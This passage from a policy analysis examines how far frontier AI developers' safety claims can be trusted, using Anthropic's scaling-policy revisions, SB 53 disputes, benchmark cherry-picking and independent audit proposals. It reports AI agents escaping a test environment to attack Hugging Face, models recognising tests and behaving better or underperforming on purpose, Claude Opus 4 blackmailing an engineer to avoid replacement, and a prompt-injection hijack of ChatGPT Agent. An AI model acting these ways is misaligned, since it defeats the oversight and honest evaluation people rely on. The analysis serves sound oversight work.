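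OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This may well have been consistent with its promises to the White House, which covered only models more powerful than those already available. But OpenAI itself decided whether its model was powerful enough for the promises to apply, much as the maker of a medical device is the first to judge its risk class.

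### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model could help create dangerous weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. If the company could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

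Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
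- **Governments had not acted.** The company had hoped that its thresholds would prompt other developers and governments to take similar measures, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **No company could meet the strictest requirements alone.** Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

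These reasons rest on the argument that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Stronger security against theft by states, for example, has moved from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not binding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

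Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was conditional from the start. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this exception to cover competitors who were about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. An observer who relied on the policy's main text would have been misled even if the company had never changed it.

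Williams and Freund worried that the revision made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they came to see it more favourably, noting that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections and preferring an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause.

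The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety joined a public statement against the company, which it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

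Anthropic also made a smaller change that deserves as much attention as the pause, because it raised a threshold just as its models were approaching it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its more capable models, so the public still had an analysis.

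On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei had said in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

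So a company can pause without having promised to, and the loss of the commitment is poor evidence of what Anthropic will do in any particular case. But nobody can hold the company to a voluntary pause. It chose when the delay would start and can choose when it ends. Amodei seems to accept this, because in the same essay he called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license.

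### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following its own safety frameworks.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them.

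*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's answer that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

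OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The company had therefore written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the test and judged the result. It may have been right at every step, but outsiders had almost no way to check.

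The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the safety reports for the models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra in September, contain no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four categories in the new one.

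OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. It might also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. That would be a failure to disclose, which is less serious than skipping the assessment. The company's records would quickly show whether it had assigned the tiers.

Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. After the first, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

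### The attack on Hugging Face

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state opened a formal investigation in August, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

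In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

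The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In August it had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

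If Bonta is right, this is the most serious case in the public record, because the false assurance was about activity that outsiders could not see and that harmed a third party. The models were experimental and unreleased, so Hugging Face would have learned nothing about them from even a perfect safety report on every product OpenAI sold.

### Misleading benchmark results

A developer can also mislead with a result that is true. In April 2025, Meta reported that Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's vanilla Maverick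 AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it did not hide it entirely. Meta also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own rules. The episode resembles Babylon's tests of a symptom checker that patients were not yet using.

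Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a more general problem with the ranking. A few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, and that chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average, even though every score is genuine. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove this error, but not the advantage of having learned from the earlier rounds what voters like.

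LMArena rejected the study, and its co-founder Ion Stoica said it contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. He also said that letting one developer submit more versions than another was not unfair if each chose how many to submit. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. But the main objection to selective reporting is that a reader who sees one result cannot correct for 26 others, and this holds whatever the researchers' motives and even if every developer had the same opportunity.

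LMArena measures what users like, and a misleading rank there is mostly a problem for customers and investors. The same method would be much more dangerous with safety tests. A developer could ask a model for help with a weapon in several ways and report only the one that didn't work. There is no public evidence that a leading developer has done this, but readers could not tell from the published result.

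### What tests cannot tell a developer

Even a developer that reports everything can be wrong, because it may have to make a claim before anyone has a good way to check it. This happened to Anthropic, which had difficulty with biology tests, and to OpenAI, which had no direct measure of autonomy.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers have reported that their own models can recognise tests too, and in some experiments models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested.

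Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of the ordinary situations where it has the chance, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A tester would measure a rate of 2%, a fifth of the true one. The tester also wouldn't know how much to correct it, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its answer or written reasoning.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, that weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that gives a tester working instructions for a weapon has shown that it can produce them. If it refuses, it may refuse everyone, or only people who look like testers. A model might also hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, so the problem can affect tests of ability as well as behavior.

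An outside tester has the same difficulty despite being independent, and may be worse off. A developer can compare test results with real conversations and examine the model's internal workings, while an outsider with limited access may have to rely on artificial scenarios that the model can more easily recognize as tests. Older medical software did not have this problem, since the symptom checkers in the vignette studies gave the same answer whether the patient was real or invented.

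### Faults that outsiders found

Outsiders have found serious faults that developers missed. OpenAI described one case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and browse the web for its user, and found two new security flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but the testers worked out how to combine the flaws with a technique that hijacks the agent through the text it reads.

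The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The attack required expertise in both ordinary security and AI, which the testers had, and this may be why the company's own staff had not found it.

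Although Hugging Face was not a tester, it discovered the July 2026 attack before the company whose agents were carrying it out. Doctors and researchers have likewise found errors in health products after release, including ChatGPT Health's failure to recognise some emergencies. In cases like these, the outsiders' advantage was often that they saw things differently or were affected themselves.

### Faults that developers disclosed

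Developers have also published embarrassing information about their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off before the launch. OpenAI had gone ahead because its measurements and trials with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation could have left out the testers' warning.

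In its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that in a fictional scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had also advised Anthropic against releasing an early version because it deceived people so often. Anthropic said that it had seen similar behaviour and had largely corrected it before release. The public learned about the early version only because Anthropic chose to publish these findings.

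In October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. In one area, it had not designed the tests to show how far a model's capabilities were below a threshold. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

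The last of these matters most, because a test without such techniques can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the risk of this was low and that all four lapses had posed minimal danger. For three of the four, its remedy included changing or clarifying the policy, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It may have had good reasons for the extension, since rushing makes tests worse. But the company found the breach, judged how serious it was and rewrote the rule without involving any outsider.

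### The cases that become public

Anyone can see that a model card is missing or compare two versions of a framework, but skipped tests and withheld results leave no public trace. The known cases therefore probably include most of the missing reports at large companies but an unknown share of the more serious failures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors who rely on public information cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

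The sample is also biased against companies that publish more. OpenAI scored highest for disclosure in the study by Wang and colleagues, yet it is the subject of the accusations under SB 53 and the lawsuit over Hugging Face. OpenAI may have had more failures than its competitors, but it is also one of the most closely watched companies in the world. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a detailed framework only because OpenAI had published one, and it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a vague framework.

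Nobody can calculate how often developers' statements are false, because there is no complete list of them and no one has checked a random sample. The cases do show that all but two of the types of failure in the table at the start of this section are realistic concerns. The exceptions are skipped tests, which remain an allegation, and selective reporting, which researchers have documented for a popularity ranking but not for safety tests. These are also the only two that an outsider could not confirm without access to the developer's internal records.

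## Do outside assessors do better?

An outside assessor who could read a developer's internal records might find a skipped test or an unpublished result. Whether the assessor would report it depends partly on who chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

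The system had reasonable formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

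The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
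- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated some readings at those plants, without warning the auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

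| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Soot readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of soot readings were over the limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% were. Many auditors had apparently chosen readings low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious.

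Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

The plants with reformed audits also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the worst plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant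 in ten.

Both groups of plants had third-party auditors, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of third-party audit works better than self-certification. Plants that measured their own emissions might have lied more than the usual auditors did, or they might have lied about as much at a lower price.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive pay for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

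The experiment is most useful as a warning about letting companies choose and pay their own assessors, as medical device makers in the EU and large AI developers in Illinois do. Even where a rule bans paying for a favourable result, as in Illinois, an auditor can still hope for another contract next year.

### Three failures of outside checks

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which had been in class III since 2003. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, had certified the company's quality system. PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants.

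TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, so the company could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive imposed no general duty to inspect records, test devices or make surprise visits, unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

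The notified body assessed one product on paper while the company sold another. The current Regulation addresses this weakness directly through unannounced visits and sample tests. If the EU allows such visits only when there is cause, as the Commission has proposed, a company that hides a fraud well may never get one.

Journalists have exposed a different problem by inventing devices that some notified bodies were willing to approve. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a metal hip replacement similar to one that had already been recalled, and found notified bodies prepared to approve it. The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten later presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a vaginal mesh implant, and three notified bodies indicated that they could certify it.

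These bodies were lenient because they competed for customers. A maker needs only one certificate to sell throughout the EU, so one lenient body can undermine all the strict ones. The stings do not show how common leniency was, because the journalists did not choose the bodies at random and never took a product to market. Since then, the EU has also required every notified body to apply for a new designation under tougher rules.

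The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a public regulator, certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but it lets some Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

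A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised the extent of this delegation. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did the FAA's work said they had perceived undue pressure. In their proposal for auditing AI developers, Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a warning about self-certification and the delegation of audits. The system looked like outside assessment but was self-certification, because the people performing the public check depended on Boeing for their careers and the regulator depended on Boeing to tell it about an important change.

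### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check, by a third party with deep access to non-public information, of a developer's claims and of how well its models and practices meet relevant standards. Such an audit combines a compliance audit with a model evaluation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or advise on assessing it, so they have an interest in the market they propose to create, as well as unusually direct knowledge of its problems.

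The proposal centers on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means that readers can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it favors the company, so it does not imply that the company is safer.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through its programming interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Anything the company conceals |
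| 2. Moderate | Several months at least; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, broken release procedures | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, training data, staff and decisions, with automated monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
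| 4. Very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. It recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, the contributors thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible, but that sufficient investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 possible in late 2027.

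The difference between the lowest two levels matters most for now. At level 1, the auditor relies largely on the company's account of what it did, and so would probably miss a skipped test if the paperwork looked complete. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads the logs, which could expose both a skipped test and a result the company chose to leave out. The level 2 auditor would also check that the model being audited is the one customers use, much as one would open a PIP implant to see what is inside.

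The assurance levels are one of eight design principles:

1. Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. Auditors should judge the whole company and not only its best-known model.
3. Every audit should state its level of assurance.
4. Access should be deep enough to support the conclusions and secure enough to protect the company's secrets.
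5. Auditors should keep monitoring, and a finding should lapse when the facts behind it change.
6. Auditors should be independent and expert.
7. Auditors should choose their own methods and document them well enough for someone else to repeat the work.
8. Reports should follow a standard structure, with a public summary and a full version for the board and sometimes the regulator.

The second principle departs most from current practice, because most outside assessments examine a single model. A developer may have dozens of versions in use, including internal ones with fewer safeguards. A favourable report on the public version could be accurate without covering the developer's most dangerous system. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came from unreleased models.

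### Too few assessors

The most immediate limit on outside assessment is the shortage of people to do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. The non-profit METR, which specialises in what models can do on their own, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. A sudden legal duty to use outside assessors could create a queue like the one medical device makers faced after 2021, when notified bodies were scarce.

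The small pool of experts also makes independence harder. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would assess, often from previous jobs, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. The paper suggests barring lead auditors from holding shares directly but letting other team members take part if they disclose theirs. This exception is meant to address the shortage of experts, but most people would not accept it for a large bank's accountants.

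Assessors may also turn down the products that most need assessment. A small audit firm could face a ruinous lawsuit if its critical report caused a developer's share price to fall, so it might prefer to examine safer products.

### Access on the developer's terms

Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those who get more usually negotiate a confidential contract with the developer, which can influence the evaluation's timing and scope, and what the evaluator may publish.

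Developers have reason to limit assessors' access, because each additional person with access is another way for a model's weights to leak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, before the assessor knows what there is to find. Secure rooms, monitored laptops and software that lets an assessor run tests without copying the model could ease this conflict between security and access, though that software has so far been tried mainly on small systems.

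Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo Research was preparing to do this work itself, but its argument about timing is still sound.

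Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement that month. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and worried that OpenAI was retreating from it. The agreements are a first phase and may still lead to more access.

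Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The objection about authority is stronger than the concern about social ties, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for asking awkward questions. Someone with friends at a company can still report honestly, and METR's openness about its ties counts in its favour.

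### Who pays the assessor

Developers and charitable donors together provide most of the money for AI assessment. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations founded in December 2025, has tried to address this with a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. For example, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest.

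Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while considering an offer from it. The standard also cannot stop a developer from using access to its next model to influence the report on its current one. Developers would have this leverage even if evaluators were unpaid, because evaluators need access to new models to continue their work.

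Funding evaluators through donations avoids payment by the developer, but it has also drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman objects that donors to evaluation groups may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Some critics thus suspect evaluators of going easy on the industry, while others suspect them of exaggerating the danger. Neither complaint is evidence that a particular report was wrong. In Gujarat, the researchers could show that reports were false because someone measured the smoke again.

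### Nothing agreed to measure against

Repeating the measurement worked in Gujarat because the state had set a numerical limit for each pollutant and everyone used the same method to measure it. Frontier AI has no such limits or shared method. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their tests inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. If two assessors disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, either of them might be dishonest, or they might have run different tests.

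Even repeating a test exactly is harder with a model than with a chimney. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, small changes in wording can alter the result, and the second assessor needs nearly the same version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum still considers replication worthwhile for results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold, partly because it can expose errors in how the developer ran the original test.

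Assessing procedures is easier to standardise. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method that uses interviews, a scoring table of good practices and a template for the final report. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They then interviewed six experts about the method. A frontier model would be much harder to assess because, unlike these two tools, it has no single defined job. The researchers also did not test whether a good score for process leads to better results.

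### Models that change after the audit

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The company might release a new version, or it might change the system around the existing model by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' questions to a different model.

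They propose matching the checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as management and security, once or twice a year, and do a separate review after a major release or serious incident. They would also use software to monitor the deployed system for changes in behavior. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and become invalid if they changed.

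Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be to trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will be overwhelmed by trivial updates. If it is too high, a developer could make a crucial change after the assessors had formed their view of the system, as Boeing did with MCAS. Auditors would also still have to rely on developers to tell them about planned changes.

### A common fund

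In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period.

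Even the smallest of these contributions would exceed the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate the most demanding audits would cost. Funding audits is therefore a smaller obstacle than staffing them, at least for the largest companies.

Like the reform in Gujarat, the plan stops companies from choosing and paying their own assessors, but it lacks the repeat checks. Gujarat's old system already rotated auditors, and they still filed false reports. Random assignment would make little difference if only two or three organisations could test for a particular danger.

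Companies could decline to contribute to the fund unless the law required it. Competitors that pool money and agree on terms may face antitrust questions, which is one reason for having an independent administrator. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which would give the industry a lot of influence over the design of its own oversight.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they cannot estimate it, and an insurer that refuses to cover a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it. Brundage and colleagues list several such options but recommend none, because there is little evidence on which would work.

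### Accreditation

An accreditation scheme would certify that auditors are competent and revoke their credentials for poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a basic qualification with specialist additions, for instance in biosecurity, and training for academics who already have many of the technical skills. A government-backed non-profit would oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal, and it would set standards, fine bad auditors and sometimes have a second auditor redo the work with the same access as the first.

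Accreditation does not guarantee good auditing. TÜV Rheinland held a state designation while PIP was deceiving it, and the auditors in Gujarat were all certified. The threat of losing a certificate matters only if someone checks the auditors' work, so the second audit is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. It is also expensive and would take up the time of scarce experts.

Timing is a problem too. A demanding qualification would shrink the pool of assessors just as governments begin to require them, while an easy one would accredit weak auditors. Without agreed methods for assessing models, an examiner could test what candidates know about AI but not whether they can reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Accreditation would be more useful once those methods exist, although the accrediting body could help develop them.

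### Government institutes

Public institutes such as America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute avoid the problem of payment because they do not need developers' fees. They can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no private firm could have. They have found faults that developers then fixed, as with ChatGPT Agent.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep pace with the industry, and that dividing the work stops any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. The staffing argument is weaker than it sounds, because the British institute had more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research had employees combined. The American centre has far fewer resources,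 so capacity seems to depend on how much a government is willing to spend.

The concern about power is more serious. A government that decides which models pass has a conflict of interest if it also buys AI for its armed forces, and it may also want its national companies to win. Government agencies can also be insufficiently sceptical, as the FAA was when it relied too heavily on Boeing. Finally, an institute that developers can refuse needs to stay on good terms with them to see the next model, just as a private evaluator does.

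### Outside assessment alongside internal work

The Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes and corporate governance but "do not replace" them. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring specialist knowledge and different methods. It says outsiders can check the developer's own tests, examine the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks.

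Hardly anyone disputes that a device's safety depends mainly on the company that makes it. A notified body does not design a pacemaker or run the factory, and a company that left safety to an assessor who visits once a year would be dangerous however good the assessor was. Most safety decisions also come up between visits, when only the company's staff are there to make them.

But calling outside assessment a complement to internal work doesn't settle who has the final word. In the forum's account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate" and to the depth they consider useful, then decide what to do with the findings. Outside experts can usefully help to design a developer's test, but they are then poorly placed to judge it. The forum also accepts that employees could carry out some of the open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the testing team. Brundage and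 colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, and the case of the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA is a good reason to agree.

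## Which features of a model should make outside assessment compulsory?

Capable assessors of frontier AI are scarce, so a law that required them to assess every model would waste most of their time. Legislators need a trigger, meaning a feature of a product or its maker that makes third-party assessment compulsory.

Some features that could trigger compulsory assessment are only proxies that help a regulator choose which models to examine. A very large training run suggests that a model may be powerful, but it is no reason to doubt the developer's claims about it. Other features are reasons not to rely on the developer's word alone. For example, if a fault could stay hidden until it had killed people, neither customers nor courts could correct a false assurance in time. Medical device law mostly uses features of this second kind. It classifies diagnostic software by how badly a wrong decision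 could hurt the patient, whereas laws on frontier models mostly use proxies.

### Training compute

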